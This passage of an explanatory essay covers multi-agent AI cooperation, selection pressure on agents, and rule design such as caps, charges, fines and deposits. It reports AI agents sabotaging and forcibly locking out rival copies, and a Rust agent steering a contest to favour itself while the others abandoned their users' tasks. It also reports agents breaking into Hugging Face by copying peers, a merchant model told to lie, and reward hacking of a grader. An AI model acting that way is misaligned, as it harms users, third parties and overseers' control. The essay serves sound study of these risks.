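Each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, they could spend tokens to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. The prompts explained the rules but didn't suggest a goal.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. Four models without this training (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) never contributed so little. Llama gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the human experiment the game was based on. o1-mini explained its choices clearly, noting that nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions and that contributing nothing would maximise its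 own payoff.

The experiment shows that competence and cooperation are different things, because an agent working for a principal who wanted tokens would have been right to free-ride, at least for that round. It does not establish that reasoning makes models selfish. The reasoning model o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting, although it contributed only about 11 tokens. The results for o1-preview, and for o3-mini at its high setting, come from one run each. The models also differ in much besides reasoning, and all date from early 2025 or earlier.

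The sanctions had limited effect because agents could avoid them by joining another group, which also makes them a weak test of environment-level rules. o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, while Llama joined it in nearly every round. The agents that joined were mostly those that least needed sanctions, and they rarely punished others. People in the human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model preferred rewards.

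The best evidence that the agents themselves are improving comes from Anthropic. Its researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model the same piece of software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, so their tasks were incompatible. Each copy started with no information about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

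With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. In most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out by force or the conflict never ended, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. They then apologised, undid what they had done and asked for a human to decide.

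The environment was the same for every model, so the improvement must come from something about the newer agents, not from better rules. Still, counting a final truce as good behaviour is generous, because the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can resort to force more quickly. Copies of one model may find it easier to understand each other than agents from rival companies would.

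Some of these truces also show how the two meanings of alignment conflict. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the software would win. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave way, abandoning the tasks their users had set. The group was better off because this ended the fight, which would have continued if all three agents had kept doing what they were told.

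Other experiments in Anthropic's report involved no conflict of aims. In one, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all began sending repeated requests, up to thirty times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Copies of a model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so behaviour that would be a nuisance from one agent can paralyse a system when every agent does it at once.

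### Harm that no single agent controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that failures of this kind could, on a large enough scale, end humanity. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If someone else takes the lead, or one person wanders off for a while, the group will still arrive. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it.

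Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Companies begin to use software that can manage staff and make business decisions, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and eventually form a network that needs nothing from the human economy. Its goods are cheap and plentiful, so governments struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people understand that the companies are pursuing production at the expense of human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the change, and both end the same way. Competitive pressure is the cause in each version, so correcting one company or AI system would only let another take its place.

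Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the post that the systems in the story sounded misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the shareholders end up with nothing, or dead, even though each company's AI is supposedly trying to benefit them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain the situation to its board and look for a way out with the other companies. He also did not think that competition forces such an outcome, since a company can invest and grow almost as fast as its rivals while still caring what its wealth is eventually used for.

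Critch answered that the boards would loosen their control. At first, a board meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first, even after the system warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can make that happen. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because small errors in each decision can add up to a large one over a million decisions.

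Christiano was not persuaded. If a system keeps its owners content from day to day while leading them toward a result they would hate, he considers that a central example of misalignment. Another participant added that honest AI advisers would warn governments of the danger in time, and that the major powers have strong reasons to prevent their own destruction.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly because they use "aligned" differently. Critch calls a system aligned enough if its owners are willing to keep using it, while Christiano asks whether it serves what they really want. By Christiano's standard, the Production Web does require a failure of alignment, because a system that follows instructions knowing that its owner will die as a result is misaligned. The story is therefore a poor argument that alignment research is irrelevant, and Critch did not claim that it was. He thought that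 changing agents' preferences and reducing competitive pressure were both valuable and probably both necessary.

Christiano's objection is much weaker against ordinary extraction. The four owners in the shared-resource example lose only part of what they could earn, and an honest agent could explain the problem to its owner but could not solve it alone. Christiano accepted that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining. Even if the owners agreed to take 10 units each, every owner would have a reason to break the agreement, so they would want a way to detect and penalise cheating. If the owners are competing sellers, the law may protect buyers by forbidding the agreement.

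## Can restrained agents survive among unrestrained ones?

Suppose the four owners never reach an agreement. Some build restrained agents that take 10 units whatever happens, and the others build maximisers, which take the amount that gives them the highest payoff. That amount is still (80 − R)/2, where R is the total the other three agents take. If there are two of each and each maximiser takes x, then R = 20 + x, so x = (60 − x)/2 and each maximiser takes 20.

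| Maximisers among the four | Each maximiser takes | Each maximiser earns | Each restrained agent earns | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 25 | 625 | 250 | 1,375 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 306 | 175 | 1,094 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | – | 1,024 |

A unit is worth the same to every agent, so in a mixed group the maximisers earn more because they take more. An owner who replaces a restrained agent with a maximiser always gains: the first to switch gains 225, the second 150, the third 106 and the last 81. Yet once all four have switched, each earns 256 instead of the original 400. The restrained agents kept to 10 units throughout, as they were trained to, but their owners stopped using them.

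### Selection without intention

Selection pressure is the tendency of owners and investors to copy, fund or keep the agents that earn more and to drop the others. It can produce a pattern of behaviour that nobody chose. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only travellers still moving are on that road. They picked it by luck, though they may look far-sighted. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even though no driver has changed course.

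Alchian argued that markets select firms in the same way. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Imitation takes the place of heredity, innovation of mutation, and profit of natural selection. An owner who tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose agent ends with the most money may therefore select for lying to suppliers without reading any transcripts. Unlike training for competitive success, this selection doesn't require any individual agent to change.

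Alchian's condition for survival is a positive profit, not the largest possible one, so a restrained agent can survive among some maximisers. If each agent costs 190 a round to run, a restrained agent covers its costs alongside one or two maximisers, but not three. However, owners who copy whichever agent earns most are rewarding agents for earning more than the others, which can push agents to take more than the Nash equilibrium amount. Suppose three agents take the equilibrium amount of 16 units and the fourth takes 20. The value of a unit falls to 12, so the fourth earns 240, less than the 256 it would have earned by taking 16. But the others earn only 192, so owners copy the fourth. This can continue until all four take 20 and a unit is worth nothing.

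*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced selection of this kind among language-model agents. Twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions involving products of five-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but the agent paid 1 for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote.

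The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. The model that reworded the prompts did not know the payment rule. The agents did not know it either, and they had no memory or feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

Over 25 rounds, accuracy in the market that fined errors rose from 37% to 94%, averaged across ten runs. In the market that charged for text, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. This market did not reward wrong answers, but the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out its working, and selection for short answers removed the working. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original prompt.

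Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control that removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. If rewording itself had any bias, it was towards longer and better answers, and selection for low cost overcame it. Selection may therefore account for only part of the rise to 94%.

We can infer little about real markets from the speed of these changes, because the charges were severe. An agent of average length in the text market initially lost 209 a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. The agents also never dealt with one another. The results still show that selecting for one trait can ruin another that nobody was watching. In this case, that would harm anyone who relied on the answers.

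### Who does the selecting?

In 2023 the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich trace his argument to the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some must leave more copies than others, and the copies must resemble the originals. AI systems meet all three, since companies deploy many kinds, drop the less successful ones and build on the rest.

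Hendrycks expects competition to make companies give their agents more autonomy and looser constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will earn less whenever an undetected offence would pay. A few conscientious developers could not prevent this outcome, because less scrupulous ones would build the agents that win. In this argument, an agent that spreads at others' expense counts as selfish even if it wants nothing.

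Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs because they decide which animals reproduce and remove the aggressive ones. Developers and buyers have the same control over which AI systems get copied. Commercial competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on it, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The arithmetic experiment also supports this reply, since buyers who penalised errors ended up with accurate agents.

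But buyers select for their own interests. Airline passengers want safe aircraft because they are on board, whereas the owner of a fishing agent gains from overfishing at the other owners' expense. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting dogs, which breeders have selected for viciousness toward other animals or toward people other than their guardian. An AI agent can resemble such a dog if it serves its owner faithfully and gains at everyone else's expense. Selection by buyers favours agents that treat buyers well, as far as buyers can check, but not agents that spare third parties. To protect third parties, Boudry and Friederich's reply depends on regulation and liability law, which they list among the pressures on developers and which are rules for the environment.

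Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close ecosystem scenarios are. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions when the damage could be irreversible. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators cannot use the distinction without measurable thresholds.

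Behaviour can also spread between agents without anyone copying the agents themselves. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) notes that the agents passed methods and goals to one another through a shared message board. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack unethical and declined. Spread of this kind is close to Alchian's imitation, but no owner chose which behaviour to copy.

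### Agents that refuse to deal with the selfish

The restrained agents in the table do badly because they cannot choose their neighbours. Even partial sorting by type would help them. Suppose an agent's three neighbours are all of its own type with probability r, and are otherwise drawn at random from a population that is almost entirely restrained. A maximiser then earns 256r + 625(1 − r) on average. Once r exceeds about 0.61, this is less than the 400 that a restrained agent earns.

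Agents can sort themselves by refusing to deal with selfish partners. Chassang asks whether this could keep a population of agents serving humans after humans have lost control of everything except the agents' initial constitutions. Each constitution is a short list of written principles, so it works as a set of agent-level instructions.

The simulated farming economy has 100 farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes the decisions for every farm. Each round, a farm chooses a seed, meets a random partner, reads the partner's constitution and accepts or refuses the trade. If both accept, each decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms then close, and the new farms that replace them go to existing ones in proportion to their investment. A new farm inherits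 its parent's constitution. A farm that gives away half its beer can therefore expect half as many new farms as one that makes the same amount and invests it all.

The constitution is also the farm's only memory. After every round, the model revises it based on recent results, with a 25% chance of first rewriting one principle from scratch. A commitment to humans can therefore disappear because the farms that keep it expand more slowly, or because revisions weaken it and use the space for notes about seeds.

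Chassang tried four starting constitutions, each in ten runs of 100 rounds. Altruists promise humans at least half their beer and trade with anyone. Enforcers make the same promise but refuse partners that do not commit to giving at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refuse partners that do not screen their own partners in the same way. Pragmatic enforcers follow all these rules for refusing partners only if humans received more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they accept any partner that gives something. They also reduce their own gift to 30% when a partner makes no commitment to humans.

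| Starting constitution | Trades completed | Beer produced | Beer given to humans | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 13.9% |
| Enforcer | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 21.6% |
| Norm enforcer | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 26.7% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33.0% |

Simple altruism faded quickly. Norm enforcers kept giving at a higher rate than ordinary enforcers, but they refused so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans the most. The four constitutions ranked in the same order with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

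None of them stopped the decline. In the last twenty rounds, the altruist, enforcer and norm-enforcer populations gave away only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic population gave more throughout, but its giving was also falling. At the end, many farms were still sacrificing trades to enforce the rules, even though enforcement no longer served its purpose and they gave humans very little.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from selection. Chassang had no control like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, in which new farms would go to parents chosen at random, so the revisions alone might have weakened the promises. The enforcers' constitutions also mention giving to humans in more than one principle, which may have protected the idea from a careless rewrite, regardless of any effect of refusing trades.

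### Two kinds of stability

Chassang's theory explains why enforcement helps and why it still fails. A very large population is deterministically stable if it returns to its previous state after a few deviants appear once. A population of ordinary enforcers is not stable in this sense, because nobody checks whether a farm enforces. A farm can stop refusing partners without losing anything, and once enough farms have stopped, those that keep all their beer go unpunished. Adding a rule that farms must check on the enforcers doesn't solve this, since nobody enforces the last rule in the chain. Norm enforcement avoids the problem because its rule requires partners to have the same rule, so a lone deviant finds nobody to trade with and dies out.

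Stochastic stability is a harder test, which norm enforcers fail. It concerns where a finite population spends most of its time when deviants keep appearing but are rare. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer, and selfish farms grow to a third of the population. The enforcers can trade with two-thirds of the farms but invest only half of what they make, while the selfish farms can trade with one-third and invest everything. The two types now expand equally fast, and with any further selfish farm, the selfish type expands faster. Only a third of an enforcing population has to switch by chance for the population to become selfish, but two-thirds of a selfish population has to switch for it to become enforcing.

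This asymmetry grows exponentially with population size. If there are N farms and enforcers give away a share s, the ratio of the time the population spends all-enforcing to the time it spends all-selfish is (1 − s)^(N−1), because giving multiplies the odds of a step toward enforcement by 1 − s at each of the N − 1 possible mixtures. For s = ½, the ratio is 1 to 512 with ten farms and 1 to about 537 million with thirty.

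Pragmatic enforcers avoid the trap by behaving selfishly while they are scarce. In the theoretical version, they trade with everyone and give nothing until they make up at least half the population. Then they start refusing outsiders, but they give only once they reach a higher threshold, which must be at least two-thirds if they eventually give half. Selfish farms never have an advantage over them. Chassang proves that, as deviants become rarer, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. The proof covers only two types and assumes that farms lose and regain their principles equally often. Chassang considers the second assumption optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Another drawback is that humans get nothing from these farms until the farms reach the higher threshold.

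All of this assumes that agents can see one another's constitutions. In the simulation, a farm cannot publish one constitution and follow another, because its partners read the same text that guides it, but a real agent might. An agent that only pretended to be an enforcer would be accepted by every partner and keep all its beer, so it could invest twice as much as an honest enforcer that gives away half. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, but that outsiders would struggle to verify that it governs every decision. Agents could judge partners by their past choices instead. Refusing to deal with a firm also has no effect if the firm is large enough to produce everything itself.

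When other farms refuse to trade with a selfish farm, their refusals work like an environment-level rule, because the selfish farm loses trade whatever its values are. But this rule exists only in the other farms' constitutions, so it weakens if those constitutions weaken.

### Competitors that cannot be bought off

Pragmatic enforcement depends on matching selfish rivals until it is safe to be generous. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a general version of this idea, which he credits to Paul Christiano and calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that an agent with good values can gather resources exactly as its rivals do and differ only in how it finally uses them. If so, good values don't put an agent at a disadvantage in the long run. They may still do little good if the competition never ends, because the agent never gets to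 use its resources well.

Carlsmith separates this question from the problem of competition that leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race or among the four maximisers. He is optimistic that coordination can solve many such problems, because every party would prefer to stop competing in this way.

He is more worried about agents whose values are themselves a competitive advantage. His extreme example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which even an agent obsessed with making paperclips would consider a waste. Nobody can bargain with it, because it wants the waste itself. In the four-agent example, an agent that valued units taken instead of payoff would reject any deal to take 10. More ordinary restraint can also be a handicap, since agents that protect fragile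 humans, stop to reflect or refuse to lie may lose to agents that do none of these things.

Carlsmith proposes constraining competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by limiting growth. He thinks the best futures would probably need a lot of constraint, even though the necessary control could turn into tyranny or stagnation. One commenter on the talk guessed that there was about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in wars between galaxies, and so put the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at roughly 20% of the future's value.

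The four-agent example needs a much more modest constraint. A cap of 10 units per agent would be enough, because maximisers and restrained agents would then earn the same and no owner would gain by replacing one with the other.

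## How do caps, penalties and access rules work, and when is each better?

If each of the four agents is capped at 10 units, a maximiser takes all 10, because whatever the others do within the cap, it would gain from taking more. The group therefore reaches the social optimum even if no agent trusts the others. The difficulty is that the rule-maker, meaning whoever runs the shared setting, has to find the right cap and enforce it. Charges, fines, deposits and licences require different knowledge and fail in different circumstances.

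### Charging for harm

The rule-maker can charge for use instead of limiting it. With a charge of 30 per unit, agent i's payoff becomes x_i(50 − X), and the method that gave 16 units each without a charge now gives 50/5 = 10. The charge equals the harm that one more unit does to the other three agents at the optimum, where they use 30 units in total. It makes each agent take account of this harm, regardless of whether the agent cares about the others.

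The charge should equal the harm at the optimum, not the harm of 48 at the unregulated equilibrium. A charge of 48 would cut use to 6.4 units each and bring the total payoff to 1,393, which is better than the unregulated 1,024 but well short of the optimal 1,600.

Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* gives examples of externalities, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing and rabbits from a game preserve that overrun the next farm. We cannot expect private contracts to fix such harm, because it falls on people outside them. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that cause such harm and pay bounties for activities with unpaid benefits. A bounty would be right if the four agents were sellers and the total included their buyers. A payment of 20 per unit sold would then bring sales to the 80 units that are best for buyers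 and sellers together, whereas a cap would restrict sales as a cartel does.

Who keeps the revenue from the charge matters a lot to the agents' owners. Each agent earns 400 and pays 300, which leaves 100, less than the 256 it had with no rule. A fixed refund of 300 to each agent would leave it with 400 without changing the incentive. If the four agents instead split the revenue equally, each would get back a quarter of its own payment, so the charge would have to rise to 40 to have the same effect.

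Software can also learn what tax to charge. *LOPT* (2023) describes a central "tax planner" that learns a tax or allowance for each agent in a group trained by trial and error, and reports that this eased conflicts between individual and collective reward. The agents train on rewards that include the tax, so it changes the agents as well as their surroundings.

### Fines and the chance of escaping them

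A cap holds only if something backs it. Where the rule-maker cannot block the eleventh unit, it has to punish agents that take it. A fine of 225 removes the gain from taking 25 units only if every breach comes to light. If the rule-maker detects one breach in four, a breach costs the agent only a quarter of the fine on average, and the fine has to be at least 900. In general, a penalty deters a self-interested agent if

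probability of the sanction × size of the sanction ≥ gain from the breach.

The size of the sanction is the total the agent loses, so if the rule-maker confiscates the 225, a further fine of 675 is enough.

This way of thinking about punishment comes from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time, so offenders differ from others in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. If offenders care only about the average result, a rule-maker can save on inspectors by catching fewer of them and fining them more. For example, catching one breach in a hundred and fining it 22,500 deters as well as catching one in four and fining it 900. But Becker added that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

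In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether rare large fines and frequent small ones have the same effect on a language model in training when the average fine is equal. The model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was rewarded by an imperfect automatic grader that gave too much reward for features such as formatting and confident detail. Random audits replaced the grader's score with a better one and fined the model for the excess. Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of its starting version 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with a large fine raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a fine one-tenth as large raised it to 71.4%. The rare audits halved the unearned share of the reward but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the way models learn, because a few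 very large fines can dominate a training update.

An agent already in use may not learn from fines. A fine then works through the owner, who changes the agent's instructions, or through the agent's own reading of the terms. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) put twelve models in charge of a company's purchasing and told them that an environmental regulation required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a breach saved $2,400. By the condition above, a fine of $2,400 deters only if detection is certain, whereas a fine of $7,200 needs a one-in-three chance of detection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as this predicts. It complied in 34% of trials when the prompt described an unlikely audit and the smaller fine, and in all trials when it described a likely audit and the larger fine. But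 it also complied every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, which an agent weighing only the fine against the saving would not do, and five of the twelve models always obeyed despite the small fine. The experiment shows how models reason about penalties, but it doesn't test how well penalties work, because nobody levied the fines.

A fine works better when it rises with the size of the violation. If the cap is 10 units and the fine is a flat 900, an agent that takes 11 units by mistake pays as much as one that takes 25 on purpose, and an agent that has decided to break the cap has no reason to stop short of 25. A fine of 120 for each unit above the cap avoids both problems. At a detection rate of one in four, the agent pays an average of 30 per excess unit, slightly more than the first excess unit is worth to it. This is Pigou's charge again, applied only above the cap. Becker likewise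 concluded that if catching offenders were certain and free, the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) gives some support to graduated penalties. In its simulated marketplace, a language-model merchant was told to lie as much as it could without losing reputation. A rule that reduced its reputation for every complaint above a tolerated level kept harm to consumers between 0.24 and 0.35 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold. The merchant was bad at judging how much it could lie without being penalised. A perfectly calculating merchant would stay within the tolerance and so do far less harm, but that harm would still rise from 0.023 to 0.088 when the chance of detecting a lie fell to 30%.

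A fine that is somewhat too small may still stop most breaches. Suppose the average penalty for breaking the cap is 150. One agent will take 25 units, because the gain of 225 exceeds the penalty. Once it does, a second agent would gain only 56 by breaking the cap, so it complies. The total payoff stays fairly close to the optimum. But the offender still earns 475 after its average fine, against 250 for each agent that obeys, so selection pressure favours the offender.

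### When the rule-maker guesses wrong

In the four-agent example, the cap and the charge lead to the same result because the rule-maker knows the payoffs exactly. Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* starts from this equivalence. The choice between a cap and a charge matters when the rule-maker has to commit to a number before knowing how much the agents will value the resource.

Suppose the rule-maker sets either a total cap of 40, split equally, or a charge of 30. The 80 in the payoff then turns out to be either 60 or 100, with equal probability. The best total is half the new figure, 30 or 50.

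| The 80 becomes | Best total | Total under the cap | Loss | Total under the charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 24 | 36 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 56 | 36 |

The loss is the square of the distance from the best total. The cap misses that total by 10 either way because it doesn't change with the news. Under the charge, the agents respond to the news because they know what a unit is now worth to them. They overreact, but miss by only 6.

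Weitzman's general result compares two slopes. As total use rises by one unit, the next unit becomes worth 1.25 less to the agent that takes it, assuming equal shares, and does 0.75 more harm to the others. Call these slopes v and h, and let s² be the variance of the agents' valuation, which is 20² = 400 here. The average advantage of the charge over the cap is then

s²(v − h) / 2v² = 400 × 0.5 / 3.125 = 64,

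which is the difference between losing 100 and losing 36. If harm steepens faster than the agents' own valuation falls, so that h is larger than v, the sign changes and the cap is better. Uncertainty about the level of harm does not appear in the formula, because it hurts both tools equally unless it moves together with the agents' valuation.

Harm is steepest when there is a threshold. Suppose the resource collapses if total use exceeds 50, leaving everyone with nothing. In the high case, the charge of 30 brings total use to 56 and destroys a resource that could have yielded 2,500, whereas the loss under the cap is still only 100.

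A rule-maker who knew about the threshold could raise the charge to 37.5. Use would then reach exactly 50 in the high case and 18 in the low one, and the average loss would be 72, less than under the cap. But this depends on knowing that the valuation can't exceed 100. If it were 101, the agents would take 50.8 and the resource would collapse, while a cap of 40 would keep use below the threshold at any valuation. And if the threshold were 45, even the best safe charge would do worse than the cap on average. Weitzman suspected for similar reasons that prices go disastrously wrong more often than quantities do.

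A cap therefore suits resources that fail suddenly, and a charge suits those where each extra unit does about the same harm as the last. Weitzman's examples of sudden change include the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming, and a shortage of specialised ball bearings that stops a whole production line. A server is similar, because extra requests do little damage until it reaches capacity. A limit would therefore have suited the agents that flooded a system with requests in Anthropic's test better than a price. Electricity that a computing centre can buy at a steady price is closer to the kind of resource that suits a charge.

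Two features of software could weaken this advice. Weitzman notes that the difference between the tools disappears if the rule-maker can adjust them continually and everyone responds at once. A platform that reprices computing power every minute comes fairly close to meeting those conditions. A charge also gains an advantage when many users' needs vary independently, because those who need the resource least cut back most. That advantage shrinks if the agents' needs all rise together, which is likely when they do the same job for similar clients.

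### Caps that agents can trade

A fixed cap per agent ignores differences between agents. Suppose two of the four use the resource more productively. When 40 units are in use, each unit is worth 60 to these two agents and 20 to the other two. With a cap of 10 units each, the total payoff is 1,600. If the agents can trade their allowances, the less productive ones will sell. At a price of 40 per unit, each seller receives 400 for an allowance that was worth 200 to it, and each buyer pays 400 for ten extra units worth 600. The total payoff rises to 2,400, while total use stays at 40.

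Weitzman credits J. H. Dales with the proposal for a market in pollution rights, in which the government fixes the total and polluters divide it up by trading. Some fisheries use tradable quotas of this kind. For a resource that collapses suddenly, tradable quotas keep the certainty of a cap and add some of the flexibility of a price. However, trading does not correct the total, so if the rule-maker sets a limit of 40 units when it should have allowed 50, the limit stays too low.

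Trading can also shift use to places that cannot sustain it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. For example, if two fishing grounds can each sustain a catch of 20 units and permits are valid in both, agents may take all 40 from one and exhaust it. For the same reason, permits for computing power should probably not be interchangeable between a busy data centre and an idle one.

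### Agents with little to lose

A fine of 900 may not deter someone who cannot pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can only lose $30,000. In Shavell's model, where parties are liable for any accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and those with somewhat more take some care but still too little.

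If the owner of one of the four agents moves the agent's earnings elsewhere after every round and leaves 400 in its account, the fine can take at most 400. At a detection rate of one in four, the average penalty is then 100, and the agent gains by breaking the cap. Detection would have to rise above 56% to deter it. No fine would deter an agent with less than 225 in its account, even if detection were certain.

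Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who cannot pay from those who escape detection. A larger fine makes up for poor detection but does not help when the offender cannot pay. An AI agent could pose both problems if its owner ran it through a company with no money and could replace the agent at any time under a new name.

The simplest response is to fine the owner. Shavell recommends extending liability to people who have assets and some control over whoever causes the harm, as the law does with employers. The rule-maker must then know who the owner is, and the owner may have few assets too. For people, the last resort is prison, which Becker saw as the usual answer when the harm exceeds what the offender could pay. Prison can deter an owner but has no obvious counterpart for software.

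A deposit solves the problem by collecting the money first. Each agent hands over 900 before it may use the resource and forfeits it if the rule-maker detects a breach. If detection improves to one breach in two, 450 is enough. But a deposit keeps out poor agents as well as dishonest ones. An agent with only 400 could not enter, even if it would never exceed the cap. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) raises this objection to asset requirements in general. Its example is a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage but causes $100,000 on average. Requiring assets of $2 million would exclude firms that were willing to pay for the average harm.

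Compulsory insurance is easier on the poor because they pay a premium rather than the whole sum. It works well if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are and set premiums to match. Shavell shows that if the insurer cannot do this, full cover may remove any reason customers have to take care. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need access to their logs or a reliable test of their conduct.

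Suspension takes away future earnings, so it can deter an agent with nothing in its account. An agent earns 400 a round if it keeps to the cap and gains an extra 225 if it breaks it. At a detection rate of one in four, a two-round ban costs an offender 200 on average, which is less than the gain, but a three-round ban costs 300, which is more. Suspension does not deter an agent in the last round, or one that can return under another name.

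A licence prevents harm in advance by admitting only agents that meet certain conditions, such as having a spending limit in their software or a verified owner. Shavell found the same strength in safety regulation, which does not depend on what offenders can pay, but noted that it is only as good as the precautions the regulator chooses. A licence also doesn't charge agents for the harm they still cause, so too many agents may enter. In the four-agent example, if four more agents enter and each takes its permitted 10 units, total use reaches 80 and a unit is worth nothing. To prevent this, the rule-maker has to limit the number of agents or cap total use. A charge works better when new agents enter. With eight agents and the original charge of 30, each takes about 5.6 units, and the total payoff is still 1,580.

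Regimentation enforces a rule without penalties. A meter that shuts off at 10 units, for example, stops every agent equally, whether it is rich or poor and even if it doesn't mind losing money. Where such a meter is possible, it is the best way to enforce a cap. But a meter can't stop a misleading sales pitch, because somebody first has to judge that the pitch is misleading.

### What the rule-maker has to observe

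| Tool | What the rule-maker must work out first | What it must observe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cap with blocking | The right limit | Every request, before granting it |
| Cap with a fine | The limit, the gain from a breach and the detection rate | Whether an agent exceeded the limit, and who can pay |
| Charge per unit | The harm from one more unit at the optimum | How much each agent takes |
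| Tradable cap | The right total | How much each agent takes and how many permits it holds |
| Deposit | The gain from a breach and the detection rate | Whether an agent broke the rule |
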